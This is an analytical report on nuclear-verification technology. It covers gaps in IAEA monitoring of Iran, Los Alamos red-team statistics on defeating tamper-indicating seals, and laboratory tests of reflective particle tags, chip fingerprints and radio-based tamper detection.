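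A longer gap makes the second and fourth steps harder. If Iran has moved, enriched or diluted any of the uranium since June 2025, the additions and removals are no longer zero, and the inspectors' first source for the figures would be Iran. A host could try to hide a removal by overstating how much uranium was lost in the bombing. Inspectors would then have to test whether the debris there could have held the declared amount.

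### Centrifuges made unobserved

Although uranium can be hidden, inspectors have a good figure for how much there was, but they have no such figure for centrifuges after February 2021. Before the attacks, they had verified more than 20,000 centrifuges installed in three enrichment plants. That count excludes any centrifuges in storage and any parts waiting for assembly.

A recount would show how many machines Iran presented, but the inspectors would have no independent total to compare that number with. They could estimate one from the workshops' capacity. For example, a workshop able to make 100 rotors a month (an invented figure) could have made about 5,200 in the 52 months between February 2021 and the first attacks. If Iran showed inspectors 4,000 rotors, it might have hidden the other 1,200, or the workshop might have worked below capacity. Purchases of special steel and carbon fiber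 could narrow the range, but only if the inspectors knew about every purchase.

The pictures that Iran kept between February 2021 and June 2022 would cover about 16 of those months, if they still exist and the inspectors can authenticate them. Nobody recorded the other 36. Iran has since reported attacks on its nuclear sites, and the IAEA has seen damage to several centrifuge workshops in satellite images. The physical evidence that inspectors might have used to reconstruct production is therefore also in worse condition.

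A new baseline may be the most the agency can get. Iran would declare its remaining centrifuges and parts, and inspectors would count and tag them and monitor the workshops from then on. This would limit future growth of the declared stock, as it did after 2016, but it would not reveal machines that Iran had left out of the declaration. Finding those would require intelligence, wider access to undeclared sites, or signs of an enrichment plant that used them.

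After monitoring is interrupted, inspectors are helped most by a recent, verified total for a material that nobody can produce in quantity without drawing on other material under inspection. Having material rather than machines to check is not always enough. North Korea's plutonium can be weighed, but only if North Korea presents it, and the estimate of how much it produced is less certain than the IAEA's figure for Iran's uranium.

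### Open removal as a warning

A seal can still serve as a warning when the host openly cuts it off, and the four cases partly support this. North Korea could not use its spent fuel without cutting seals that inspectors were watching. When it cut them, the world knew within days, almost four years before the first nuclear test. Iran, too, had to either leave its centrifuge equipment alone or break the seals openly.

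But removal is a weak guide to what the host intends. A government may remove cameras to hide weapons work, to gain leverage in negotiations, or to punish the Board for a resolution. Suppose, for illustration, that an inspecting party puts the chance that a host plans to cheat at 10%. It believes that a host with such plans would remove the cameras with a probability of 50%, and one that only wanted to bargain with a probability of 20%. After a removal, the chance that the host plans to cheat is

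(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 22%.

The removal has more than doubled the suspicion, but the host is still more likely to be bargaining. Better evidence would have to come from watching what the host does next, which the removal has made harder.

When the seals came off in Iran in 2006, inspectors stayed and could measure what the declared plants produced. In North Korea, the removal of seals gave warning, but inspectors had to leave and could not measure how much plutonium the country then extracted. Iran's removal of cameras in 2022 falls between these cases, since inspectors could still measure its uranium but could not follow its centrifuge production. When bombs destroy the equipment, inspectors cannot treat its loss as a signal from the host.

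The value of an early warning also depends on the response to it. North Korea tested a weapon despite the warning, and referring Iran to the Security Council in 2006 did not stop it from enriching uranium. An agreement can make the warning more useful by requiring notice before seals or equipment are removed, a joint inventory on the last day, and the immediate handover of all recorded data. At Isfahan in August 2005, the IAEA had time to install cameras before Iran broke the seals, so inspectors could see the plant start up.

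## Red-team tests of seals

From 1992, physicist Roger Johnston led the Vulnerability Assessment Team, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne National Laboratory. The team tried to defeat seals to find their weaknesses, and it found a way to defeat every design it studied in detail.

### From 79 designs to 244

In *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* (1995), Johnston, Garcia and Grace examined 79 passive seals, some of which were in use or under consideration for nuclear security, weapons control and nuclear material accounting. They learned to defeat all 79 with quick, simple methods.

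A year later, *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) reported on 94 designs, of which 91 were passive and three electronic. Adhesive tapes and metal cable seals made up almost half of the sample, and only two designs were passive fiber-optic seals. The team demonstrated 132 defeats, between one and three for each design. A defeat took a well-practiced person working alone 4.3 minutes on average, ranging from 3 seconds to 125 minutes. The tools, supplies and outside services for a single defeat cost $56 on average and never more than $750. Some attacks required the manual skill of an average artist or artisan, but many didn't.

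Expensive seals hardly did better than cheap ones. The correlation between a seal's price and the time needed to defeat it was 0.08, so price accounted for only about 0.6% of the variation in defeat time. Each extra dollar added less than one second to the defeat time on average. These figures cover only time, so they would not show whether defeating the expensive seals left traces that a careful inspector was more likely to find.

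The team kept testing more designs. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) described 289 attacks, and *Towards Better Tamper and Intrusion Detection* (2003), a set of slides by the same authors, gave detailed figures for 198 designs. Johnston's article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* (2006) raised the totals to 244 designs and 393 attacks.

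| | 94 designs | 198 designs | 244 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks demonstrated | 132 | 289 | 393 |
| Mean defeat time | 4.3 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Median defeat time | Not given | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Mean cost of tools and supplies | $56 | $126 | $78 |
| Median cost of tools and supplies | Not given | $8 | $5 |
| Mean time to devise an attack | Not given | 6.1 hours | 2.3 hours |
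| Median time to devise an attack | Not given | 36 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Correlation of price with defeat time | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The figures for 94 and 198 designs are averages over all the attacks, while the times and costs for 244 designs cover only the fastest attack on each, so the drop in mean defeat time from 3.9 to 1.4 minutes does not show that seals got worse. The medians are more informative than the means because a few slow or costly attacks raise the means.

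Johnston and Warner reported in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* that 19% of the 244 designs, or about 46, played a role in nuclear safeguards. That is far more than the handful the IAEA uses. Johnston's team also used "nuclear safeguards" to mean the measures a country takes to protect its own material, so many of the 46 probably had other users.

The statistics do not give separate results for individual IAEA seals. Johnston wrote that seals with complex patterns were often easier to counterfeit or transfer than one might assume, and that the devices that read them tended to be easy to deceive. He considered the COBRA perhaps the most important seal of this kind, but gave no figures for it. None of these studies can have covered the newer FVPS.

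### Who decided that a defeat had worked

The team counted an attack as a defeat if it reliably went undetected under the inspection procedure used for that seal in the field. When the team had no particular user in mind, it followed the manufacturer's recommended procedure. If there was none, the team devised one it considered typical, which meant that the attackers also chose the procedure they had to defeat.

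Los Alamos National Laboratory gave a breakdown of how the team knew that its 393 attacks worked:

| Basis for calling the attack a defeat | Share of attacks |
|---|---|
| Rigorous blind or double-blind tests with the seal's users or inspectors | 7% |
| Less formal tests in which users or inspectors missed the attack | 7% |
| Users or inspectors watched a demonstration and agreed that it would work | 22% |
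| A briefing convinced the users | 30% |
| The team's own judgment, with no user available | 34% |

Only about 55 of the attacks (14%) are supported by a test in which users or inspectors examined the attacked seal and missed the tampering. The evidence for the rest is opinion, although many of those opinions came from users who had little reason to want their seals to fail. The article does not say how many tampered seals the inspectors caught in the blind tests, or how many intact ones they rejected, so it gives no value for p, the chance that an inspector recognizes tampering.

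Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, argued that a simple, quick and cheap attack probably doesn't need a very realistic test. That is reasonable for testing whether somebody can open and restore the seal, but whether an inspector will later notice a faint mark is harder to judge without asking inspectors to look. He also wrote that sponsors rarely pay for rigorous tests, which are expensive and hard to make realistic.

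Blind tests have their own biases. Johnston and Garcia noted that security managers often send their best inspectors, who know that a test is under way and do not follow their usual routine. An attack that fools them would probably also fool a tired inspector. But inspectors on high alert may also reject more intact seals than they would in routine inspections.

Whether a defeat goes undetected also depends on how closely inspectors examine the seal. Johnston and Garcia graded defeats by whether they would survive the usual inspection, an unusually careful look at the outside, a careful look inside the opened seal, or the best available forensic methods. They put about 15% of their 289 defeats in the last group because they could think of no technique that would reveal them, so some examination might have revealed the other 85%. This is a reason to prefer the IAEA's old practice of taking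 metal seals back to Vienna and opening them to inspecting only the outside.

The most direct test of human judgment in the series used consumer packaging instead of seals. At a 2006 security seals symposium in California, 71 experts in tamper detection examined packages, some of which a college student on Johnston's team had tampered with using simple methods. Johnston and Warner reported that the experts' answers were statistically the same as random guessing. This is good evidence that general experience does not make someone good at spotting tampering, but weaker evidence about nuclear seals, because an inspector can compare a seal, unlike an ordinary package, with a record of its individual marks.

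Real inspections also produce doubtful cases. Johnston and colleagues gave a rule of thumb that inspectors cannot tell whether tampering has occurred for about 2% of the seals they check, with a range of 0.1% to 5%. The causes include manufacturing faults, incorrect attachment, wear and accidental damage. If the rule held for the 16,000 metal seals the IAEA checked each year, the agency would have about 320 doubtful cases annually. A host could hope that a slightly imperfect attack would pass as one of them. Johnston and colleagues therefore advised users to decide in advance how to handle doubtful seals.

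### How the team chose seals and attackers

The team's 100% success rate is less sweeping than it sounds because the seals were not a random sample. More than 5,000 designs existed, and the team studied those that its clients used or that it had some other reason to examine. If it had drawn 244 designs at random and defeated all of them, one could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.2% of all designs would have withstood the team, because

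1 − 0.05^(1/244) ≈ 0.012.

The calculation does not apply without random selection. Only six of the 198 seals were active electronic designs, so the finding that electronic seals were no harder to defeat than mechanical ones is based on a small group.

The attackers were also unusual. Johnston listed an artist, a former automobile body repairman, an industrial psychologist, physicists, mechanical technicians and students. They studied how people used a seal in practice, experimented with it, and collected ideas for attacks before criticizing any of them. They then discarded the impractical ideas and developed the best. The team identified at least 105 types of attack, in broad classes that include restoring an opened seal, substituting a copy, tampering with records or readers, and exploiting mistakes or dishonest staff.

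Most treaty hosts could assemble a group at least as capable. The team also worked under limits that a state would not face. Clients often gave it a single sample and wanted it back undamaged, although the best assessments need dozens or hundreds of seals, some of which the testers destroy. Johnston's attackers used only tools and supplies that almost anyone could buy. Their results may therefore understate what a state could do.

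### From the workbench to a monitored site

The defeat times are for someone who has already learned the attack. The median of 12 minutes to devise an attack excludes practice, and Los Alamos National Laboratory acknowledged that becoming proficient often took much longer. A first attack also requires a supply of similar seals, suitable tools and somewhere to work in secret.

At a workbench, a failed attempt costs the attacker one seal. At a monitored site, it leaves a damaged seal that the host has to explain. Suppose that a practiced attacker succeeds 95% of the time and has to open ten containers. The chance of ten successes in a row is

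0.95^10 ≈ 0.60,

so there is a 40% chance of spoiling at least one seal. Johnston suggested that an inspected country might blame a forklift for a botched attack. That might work once, but several such accidents would look suspicious.

Speed matters less to a host than to a thief, because a thief has to finish before a guard returns, while a host may have three months between inspections. Whether an attack on a seal takes 43 seconds or two hours makes little difference to the host unless a camera covers the area. A camera that takes a picture every five minutes has about a 14% chance of photographing a 43-second attack that starts at a random moment, but it would photograph a two-hour attack about 24 times. The host must also open the container and move its contents, which may take much longer than defeating the seal.

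The median marginal cost of attacking another seal of the same design with the same tools was nine cents. In a real violation, the cost of tools would matter far less than the need for staff to keep the secret and the consequences of discovery, neither of which a workbench test can measure.

### Better procedures and training

Johnston thought that cheap changes could greatly improve most seals, and his team did not advise people to give them up. He complained that people who learned that seals could be defeated often denied it or concluded that "seals are no good so we shouldn't use them".

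The team considered 60% of the 393 attacks simple and inexpensive to counter. It thought another 27% had feasible countermeasures that were more difficult or costly, which leaves 13% without a practical remedy. Most of the simple countermeasures changed how people attached and inspected seals, and the rest were small changes to the seals themselves.

These percentages refer to attacks, and a host needs only one that works. If a seal has two known attacks, each with an independent 87% chance of having a feasible countermeasure, the chance that both do is

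0.87^2 ≈ 0.76.

The team based its confidence in its countermeasures mainly on its own experience, because clients rarely paid to test them. Johnston and Garcia pointed out that a countermeasure can introduce new weaknesses, so a modified seal needs another assessment, which it rarely gets. Johnston and colleagues reported that users almost never made the simple changes that could have improved their seals.

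The most plausible remedy the team proposes is training inspectors on likely attacks. Inspectors would learn the weaknesses of the seal they use and handle attacked and intact samples to practice telling them apart. The symposium test supports this indirectly, because general expertise helped little there. But neither that test nor the team's statistics compare inspectors before and after such training.

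If training worked, the benefit could be large. In the earlier example of a store with 1,000 containers, ten of them covertly opened, checking 200 gave a 46% chance of detection when the inspector recognized 30% of defeats. If training doubled recognition to 60%, the chance would rise to

1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.6)^10 ≈ 0.72.

As before, this holds only if each defeat has an independent chance of being recognized. Training on known attacks may not help much in recognizing a new one.

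Treaty inspections need some procedures of their own. Johnston observed in 2001 that few seals seemed designed for disarmament. This matters partly because inspectors may have to watch while the host's staff attach or remove a seal. A dishonest technician could leave it partly open or substitute another one. In *Nuclear safeguards and security* (2005), Johnston, Warner and colleagues proposed procedures that include surprise inspections and keeping used seal parts for examination.

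They also criticized the IAEA for doing few or no background checks on its employees, since an insider could undermine even a good seal. They acknowledged that such checks are expensive, raise privacy problems and cannot eliminate the risk. *Challenges in national nuclear security need specific viable solutions*, a letter in Physics Today, made the same criticism of the IAEA and described tamper detection as a largely unsolved problem.

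### Seals that erase a secret

Johnston believed that conventional seals have a basic flaw because they must preserve evidence of an opening until an inspector arrives, which gives an intruder time to hide the evidence or fit a fresh copy. He proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which store a secret showing that they have not been opened and erase it when someone opens them. An intruder then cannot hide the opening by repairing the seal or fitting a copy, because neither would contain the secret.

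The team built several versions, including a small electronic device called the Time Trap, which goes inside the container. It works as follows:

1. The inspector switches the device on, and it chooses a secret number, called a key. The inspector writes the key down and closes the container.
2. Every minute, the device uses the key and the current time to calculate a two-letter code, but displays nothing.
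3. When a sensor detects light, the device erases the key. The display then permanently shows the time of opening and the code for that minute.
4. The inspector who opens the container checks that the displayed time is correct and that the code matches the one calculated from the key.

Suppose a host opens a container at 02:17 on April 19 and an inspector opens it at 09:30 on June 2. The host can read the code for April 19, but it doesn't reveal the code for June 2, and the key no longer exists. A counterfeit display would have to show the right code for the time the inspector arrives. Each of the two letters has 13 possible values, so there are 169 codes and a single guess has about a 0.6% chance of being right.

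This protection depends on the sensor noticing the entry. If it misses one entry in ten, for example, the overall chance of detection is

0.9 × (168/169) ≈ 0.895.

A better sensor could improve that result, but a longer code would barely help. The remaining problems Johnston and Warner listed included ways to bypass the sensors, battery life, protection of the secret, and unknown reliability and false alarm rates. They also acknowledged that their prototypes might not be the best use of the idea.

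Long storage creates further difficulties. A cheap clock may drift by three seconds a day, or four and a half minutes over 90 days, so the inspector would have to accept a wider range of times or use a more accurate clock. The inspector also has to open the container to check the Time Trap, which suits a truck at the end of its journey but not a spent fuel cask that has to stay closed for decades. Other versions communicate by radio or cable and release their secret only to someone with a password. An inspector can check those without opening the container, but must keep the password safe for as long as the seal is in use.

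Headquarters can withhold the correct code from the inspector and ask for the one on the seal's display. An inspector who has not checked the seal cannot supply it. This benefit does not depend on how strong the seal is. Reporting an ordinary seal's serial number proves only that somebody read the number, not that they examined the seal for damage.

The case that Los Alamos National Laboratory's four prototype seals are more secure than conventional ones is mostly theoretical. Their inventors rated the prototypes high or medium to high in security and conventional seals low. An outside team's attempt to defeat the prototypes would be stronger evidence. Johnston believed that every seal would always have some weakness. Parts for the Time Trap cost about $8, so price was not the main obstacle to adoption. Johnston wrote that he found very little interest in Washington in better seals.

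The IAEA's EOSS seals and NGSS cameras work on a similar principle, deleting their keys when someone tampers with their housings. Sandia's RMSA seals send regular status messages, which resembles another of the team's ideas, a monitor that keeps sending an "all OK" signal until tampering stops it.

### What other measures can make up for

According to DSIAC, a US defense information center, the IAEA is concerned that someone could defeat its seals by bypassing and then repairing them, or by counterfeiting them. The agency's methods partly address Johnston's criticism, because it does not usually rely on an intact seal alone. It also keeps accounts of nuclear material, uses cameras and sensors, and sometimes pairs different seals on the same container.

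Measuring the contents is the most useful backup because it does not depend on the seal. Suppose that the host has removed material from the ten opened containers in the store, and that inspectors measure the contents of 50 containers at random, whatever their seals look like. If the measurement always reveals a removal, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

Combined with the 46% chance from checking 200 seals, the total rises to about 68% if the two checks are independent.

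Camera coverage also makes a seal harder to attack. But Johnston and Garcia warned that it is extraordinarily difficult to analyze how layers of security interact. A host that can cut the power or corrupt the inspection records may affect several layers at once.

Replacing an old seal design makes what attackers have learned about it useless. Johnston's figures suggest that this may not help for long with ordinary seals, since the team devised half of its fastest attacks in 12 minutes or less. Replacement is worthwhile if the new design is much harder to attack. Since the Los Alamos studies, the IAEA has tried to make such a design with the FVPS, and Sandia with the Puck, which turns dark. *Color-changing materials could safeguard nuclear material, other valuable substances* (Rappe, 2024) presented the Puck to the public.

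### Demonstrations since the Los Alamos studies

Argonne National Laboratory's *Adversarial Vulnerability Assessments* (2012) reports that the team had worked on well over 1,000 security devices, systems and programs. These included locks, voting machines and medical devices, so the figure cannot be added to the count of 244 seals.

At a Black Hat security conference, Jamie Schwettmann and Eric Michaud of i11 Industries presented ways to defeat a long list of commercial tamper-evident devices. *Hacking Tamper-Evident Devices* (Schneier, 2011) cites a report that they used mostly common items, with tools such as drills for the more difficult devices. The presentation supports the claim that many commercial products are weak, but it doesn't provide a detection rate for trained inspectors, and the devices included everyday packaging seals as well as cargo locks.

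Tests of strength and durability can show whether a seal survives heat, knocks and rough handling. Johnston considered them useful but insisted that they are no substitute for having creative people try to defeat the seal. The outside reviews of the IAEA's sealing systems may include such attempts.

### Test results and the service record

Johnston's team defeated every seal design it studied in detail, yet the IAEA has used tens of thousands of seals a year without a known major failure of the safeguards system. This could be because hosts have seldom tried to defeat seals covertly, or because some have succeeded without being detected.

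A record of no detected tampering is strong evidence that seals have not been defeated only if inspectors recognize a good share of defeats. The Los Alamos results make that hard to assume for quick field inspections. They provide much less evidence about recognition in the IAEA's laboratory, and none about how often hosts have tried to defeat seals. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2010) lists seals among the safeguards most at risk of becoming a show of security. The paper accepts that such a show can be useful, but considers it dangerous when it is not recognized as a show. A beatable seal may still deter a host that does not know its chance of being caught and would suffer badly if it were.

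The IAEA could measure how often its laboratory staff recognize defeated seals by mixing some, unannounced, with the seals they examine. If the staff recognized 54 out of 60, the true rate for such defeats would probably be between 80% and 95%. Including intact seals that look worn would also show how often the staff raise false alarms. The results would apply only to the attack methods in the sample, so the agency would have to repeat the test whenever a red team found a new one.

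## Laboratory tests of physical fingerprints

A physical fingerprint is a random structure that an inspector can measure in seconds but a forger would have to reproduce piece by piece. The scratches inside a metal cap seal and the severed fibers of a COBRA seal are simple examples. Laboratory tests of physical fingerprints produce error rates, because software compares two measurements and calculates a score. Johnston's team, by contrast, could seldom say how often an inspector would have noticed its attacks.

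### The reflective particle tag

Sandia developed the reflective particle tag to identify missiles and other items limited by START, the US-Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear arms, although the treaty ended up relying on simpler serial numbers. The tag is a patch of clear adhesive full of flakes of hematite, an iron ore with flat, shiny facets. Merkle, Horak and colleagues, in *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication*, gave the original recipe as 28% resin and 72% flakes by weight. The tag works as follows:

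1. The inspector cleans the surface, applies the mixture and hardens it with an ultraviolet lamp, which takes a few minutes.
2. The inspector docks a reader, which contains a camera and four lights, onto a frame around the tag.
3. The reader takes one picture with each light, and the inspecting party stores the four pictures under the tag's identification number.
4. At the next visit, the inspector docks the reader again and takes four new pictures, and software compares them with the stored ones.

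A flake looks bright only if its tilt sends the light into the camera. With the original reader, a flake more than one or two degrees off stays dark. Each light therefore brightens a different set of flakes, so a forger would have to copy the flakes' tilts as well as their positions. *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication* (Gonzales, Wang and colleagues, 2009) reports that two pictures of the same tag under different lights resembled each other no more than pictures of two different tags did.

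### What the matching scores measure

The software that Gonzales and colleagues tested finds distinctive features in both pictures and pairs those that look alike. It then searches for a single combination of shift, rotation and change of scale that lines up as many pairs as possible. The score is the share of the new picture's features that line up. From 4,932 pictures of 244 tags, the team took one picture of each tag and compared it with all the others, making about 1.2 million comparisons.

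| | Comparisons | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tag, same light | 1,005 | 45.47% | 3.28% | 55.42% |
| Different tag or light | 1,192,297 | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.46% |

Any threshold between 0.46% and 3.28% would have separated the two groups perfectly. The lowest genuine scores came from out-of-focus pictures. As a second check, the team rejected any match that needed a large shift, a rotation of two degrees or a 2% change of scale, because a docked reader always returns to nearly the same position. Every genuine pair passed this check and no other pair did.

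The software made no errors in 1,005 trials, but the trials were not fully independent because they involved only 244 tags. If they had been independent, this result would give 95% confidence that the software wrongly rejects fewer than 0.3% of genuine pictures. Similarly, the 1.2 million comparisons involved fewer than 30,000 different pairs of tags.

A high score is good evidence that the tag is the original, but it doesn't show that the tag is intact. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledged that their software could not detect changes to small areas. If somebody replaced a tenth of a tag that normally scores 45%, the score might fall to about 41%, which is well within the normal range. The team planned to subtract one picture from the other to find such areas. The software would then have to distinguish a harmless scratch from a cut.

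### Setting a threshold

False acceptance means accepting a copy or substitute as genuine, and false rejection means rejecting a genuine tag. If the software accepts every score of at least t, then

false acceptance rate = P(score ≥ t, given a copy)

false rejection rate = P(score < t, given a genuine tag).

The scores in the Sandia test left such a wide gap that the exact threshold hardly mattered. It would matter if wear lowered the scores of genuine tags and a skilled forger raised those of copies. Suppose that after some years in the field, genuine tags score 20% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Purpose-made copies score 4%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If both sets of scores follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, the error rates are as follows:

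| Threshold | False rejection | False acceptance | False alarms among 200 genuine tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.5% | 16% | 1 |
| 10% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5 |
| 13% | 8% | 0.13% | 16 |

The 10% threshold makes the two rates equal, but that is no reason to choose it. A false rejection costs the inspectors a new measurement and may start a dispute, while a false acceptance could hide a violation. A host that can test its copies in advance also needs only one that works. If it makes 100 copies and each has an independent 2.3% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

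1 − 0.977^100 ≈ 0.90.

At the 13% threshold, the chance falls to about one in eight. The inspecting party therefore has good reason to keep its readers and stored pictures away from the host.

If a match were required under all four lights, a copy would pass at the 10% threshold about three times in ten million, assuming the four results were independent, but false rejections would rise to about 9%. The gain would be smaller if a forger who placed the flakes well enough to pass under one light usually passed under the others too.

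### Adhesion and reader failures

Someone could move a tag to another item if it comes off in one piece, so the adhesive matters as much as the pattern. Merkle and colleagues pulled samples of the original mixture from aluminum, stainless steel, circuit boards, plastic and other surfaces at temperatures between −41 and 71 °C, and the force they needed varied considerably. At room temperature, the original mixture had the weakest but most consistent grip of the mixtures they tested. The flakes shade the resin beneath them from the ultraviolet light, so the resin hardens unevenly.

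The team also tried a two-part epoxy that sets in about five minutes without a lamp. At room temperature and at −50 °C, the samples usually broke inside the adhesive before they came away from the surface, as a tag should. On painted steel at −50 °C, however, the paint gave way. An inspecting party would therefore do better to attach the tag to bare metal. The original resin had been through an extensive security evaluation, and the team wrote that the epoxy would need its own.

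In 1,543 trials with three tags, the team removed and repositioned the reader before each reading. The system worked in 86% of the trials and verified the tag in each of those. In the other 14%, the software failed to acquire or handle the data, most often because it could not read the tag's label.

### Reading a tag without touching it

A host may refuse to let an inspector press a reader against a weapon. Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues pointed out in *Development of a Non-contact Reader System for Reflective Particle Tags* that certification, in which the host satisfies itself that equipment is safe, can also be easier if the reader doesn't touch the item. A non-contact reader can work on curved surfaces, where the frame of the original tag doesn't fit, and it can shorten the time inspectors spend near radiation.

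*Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags* (Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, 2014) describes a prototype that reads a tag from about 10 cm away. Crosshairs on a screen help the inspector line up the reader. When the alignment is good enough, the camera takes about 100 pictures in just over a second, and the software keeps the four sharpest for each of three lights. The reader varies its focus during the burst so that every part of an uneven tag is sharp in some of the pictures (Smartt, 2014, *Status of Non-Contact Handheld Imager for Reflective Particle Tags*).

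Because nobody can hold a reader perfectly still, the designers widened the beams of light. Flakes up to six degrees out of alignment now appear in the picture, compared with 1.7 degrees for the contact reader. About 12 times as many flakes are visible, so a forger would have more to copy but would not need to set each one as accurately. The new camera also records the flakes' shapes in more detail. Smartt and colleagues estimated that the new reader was three times as secure overall, but they called the comparison very rough. It measured only how distinctive a tag's picture is, which is one part of what makes the tag hard to copy.

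They set the threshold at 5%, which they described as arbitrary. In tests on two tags, comparisons between pictures of the same tag scored between 7.9% and 35.6%, and comparisons between the two tags scored practically zero. Both tags were ordinary, so the test does not show how a deliberate copy would score. Development continued, and a patent on the method, *Non-contact rapid reader system for reflective particle tags* (2020), followed six years later.

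### Fingerprints an item already has

An intrinsic fingerprint identifies an item by its own structure, as the IAEA's laser scans of welds do. During the START period, American researchers worked on an ultrasonic version for rocket-motor casings made of fibers wound in resin. Winding leaves small gaps, pockets of resin and irregular fiber crossings under the surface that differ from one casing to the next.

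An inspector presses a probe against a marked patch, and the probe sends pulses of sound into the casing. Each irregularity returns an echo. If sound travels through the material at 3,000 meters a second, the echo from a gap 5 mm down comes back after about 3.3 millionths of a second. The inspector moves the probe across the patch to map the echoes and compares the map with an earlier one, just as inspectors compare pictures of a reflective particle tag.

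Nobody can peel off this kind of fingerprint, and cutting out the patch to fit it to another casing would weaken a structure that has to withstand the pressure of burning fuel. But the probe has to touch the missile at exactly the same place each time, and the host may worry that the echoes reveal how it built the casing. Temperature changes the speed of sound, and the resin may crack as it ages, so the software has to tolerate some differences between scans.

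### Fingerprints in silicon

A silicon physically unclonable function is a circuit that turns the slight differences between chips from the same production line into data. It receives a challenge, a string of ones and zeros, and produces a response that depends on both the challenge and the chip. In one common design, the challenge sets the route for two electrical signals that race through the circuit, and the response records which arrives first. Another design uses ordinary memory cells, each of which settles at one or zero when the chip is switched on. Most cells settle the same way every time.

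"Most" is not enough for a cryptographic key, in which every bit has to be right. Suppose that each bit of the response has a 10% chance of changing between readings. A 128-bit key taken directly from the response would come out correctly about once in 700,000 attempts. Error correction solves this. A simple version has four steps:

1. The chip chooses a random key and writes out each of its bits 15 times.
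2. It compares this longer string with its response and stores a record of where the two differ.
3. When it needs the key again, it measures a new response and uses the record to rebuild the longer string, with about 10% of the bits wrong.
4. It takes a majority vote within each group of 15 bits.

The chance of an error anywhere in the key is now about 0.4%, compared with about 30% if the groups had seven bits. The stored record doesn't reveal the key as long as the response bits are random and independent. The key is absent while the chip is off, so an intruder cannot read it then.

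Researchers have defeated some chip fingerprints that were designed to be unclonable. Some collected responses from racing circuits and trained software to predict the rest. Others used specialized laboratory equipment to make a second chip start up with the same memory pattern as the first. Designers responded by combining several racing circuits, limiting how many responses anyone can collect, and keeping the responses inside the chip. Researchers then used better learning software to predict the responses of some combined circuits. A treaty host could hold a chip for years, which would give it time to try both kinds of attack.

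A physically unclonable function can also cover a whole circuit board. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier design in which the electrical properties of a fine mesh around the board produce the key. Piercing the mesh changes these properties, so the chip can no longer recover the key. Unlike the housing of an EOSS seal, such a cover doesn't need constant monitoring.

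### Radio waves inside a computer case

Meshes are hard to manufacture and don't suit large or awkwardly shaped equipment. Staat and colleagues tried radio waves instead. Two antennas inside a metal case repeatedly measure how the waves bounce between its walls and contents. Inserting an object changes the pattern, and if the change exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm and the computer erases its secrets.

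The team used a robot to lower needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminum box, the system could detect a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside. The system was less sensitive near the walls, and it responded little to a 0.3 mm needle over the first 10 mm of insertion.

A working server was harder to monitor because its fans moved and its processors heated and cooled by more than 20 °C as their workload changed. The team first recorded 300 measurements without tampering and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most. During the next ten days, the robot repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm through 117 holes. The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 holes with a laboratory instrument, and at 90 to 108 with radio chips costing less than $5 each. These figures exclude another 53 usable holes, mostly in an area that the antennas barely covered.

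The team set the threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms during the test, so their absence is weak evidence that none would occur over a longer period. The laboratory instrument could make about 12.6 million averaged measurements a year, so even one random error per million measurements would make the server erase its secrets about once a month.

Staat and colleagues listed further limits. They had not tested the effects of the heat, cold, humidity and knocks a server might be exposed to in transport, and they had used only metal needles. A temporary loss of power also has to count as an intrusion.

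Four years later, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, added a panel of 64 small reflectors to a desktop computer. Each reflector has two states, so the system can change how radio waves travel through the case. The robot inserted a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm deep at 250 positions. The team then compared random settings of the panel with one chosen to reduce the influence of a fan:

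| Panel setting | Fan and threshold | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Random | Fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
| Optimized | Fan off | 0% | 25% |
| Optimized | Fan on, same threshold | 2.4% | 20% |
| Optimized | Fan on, new threshold | 0% | 23% |

With random settings, a single fan made the system almost useless at any threshold. The optimized setting removed most of the fan's effect, but the system still missed at least one needle in five. The comparison used a narrow band of radio frequencies, which fits more easily within radio regulations. Over a band 350 times as wide, the system had detected the needle at every position.

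The panel also protects against a host that builds a replica of the computer, learns how an intrusion changes the radio pattern, and transmits a signal to cancel the change. That signal depends on the state of all 64 reflectors, which the host doesn't know. In the best frequency ranges, the system missed fewer than 10% of the needles despite such interference. The system must therefore keep the panel's settings secret, as an EOSS seal does with its keys. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues left the system's long-term stability for later work.

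### Monitoring a room from a distance

In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to a whole room. They intended the method for stored nuclear warheads, which a host might not want inspectors to visit or film. They tested it in a 6-meter steel shipping container with empty drums inside, adding two antennas and 20 small aluminum mirrors. Each mirror was on a motor with 200 positions.

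A challenge consists of a position for every mirror, and the response is the strength of the signal between the antennas at 100 frequencies. During a single visit, the inspector measures the responses to a secret list of random challenges, and the room is then closed. Later the inspecting party sends these challenges from abroad, using each only once, and the host must return the responses within seconds. If the room has changed, the responses will no longer match the inspector's measurements.

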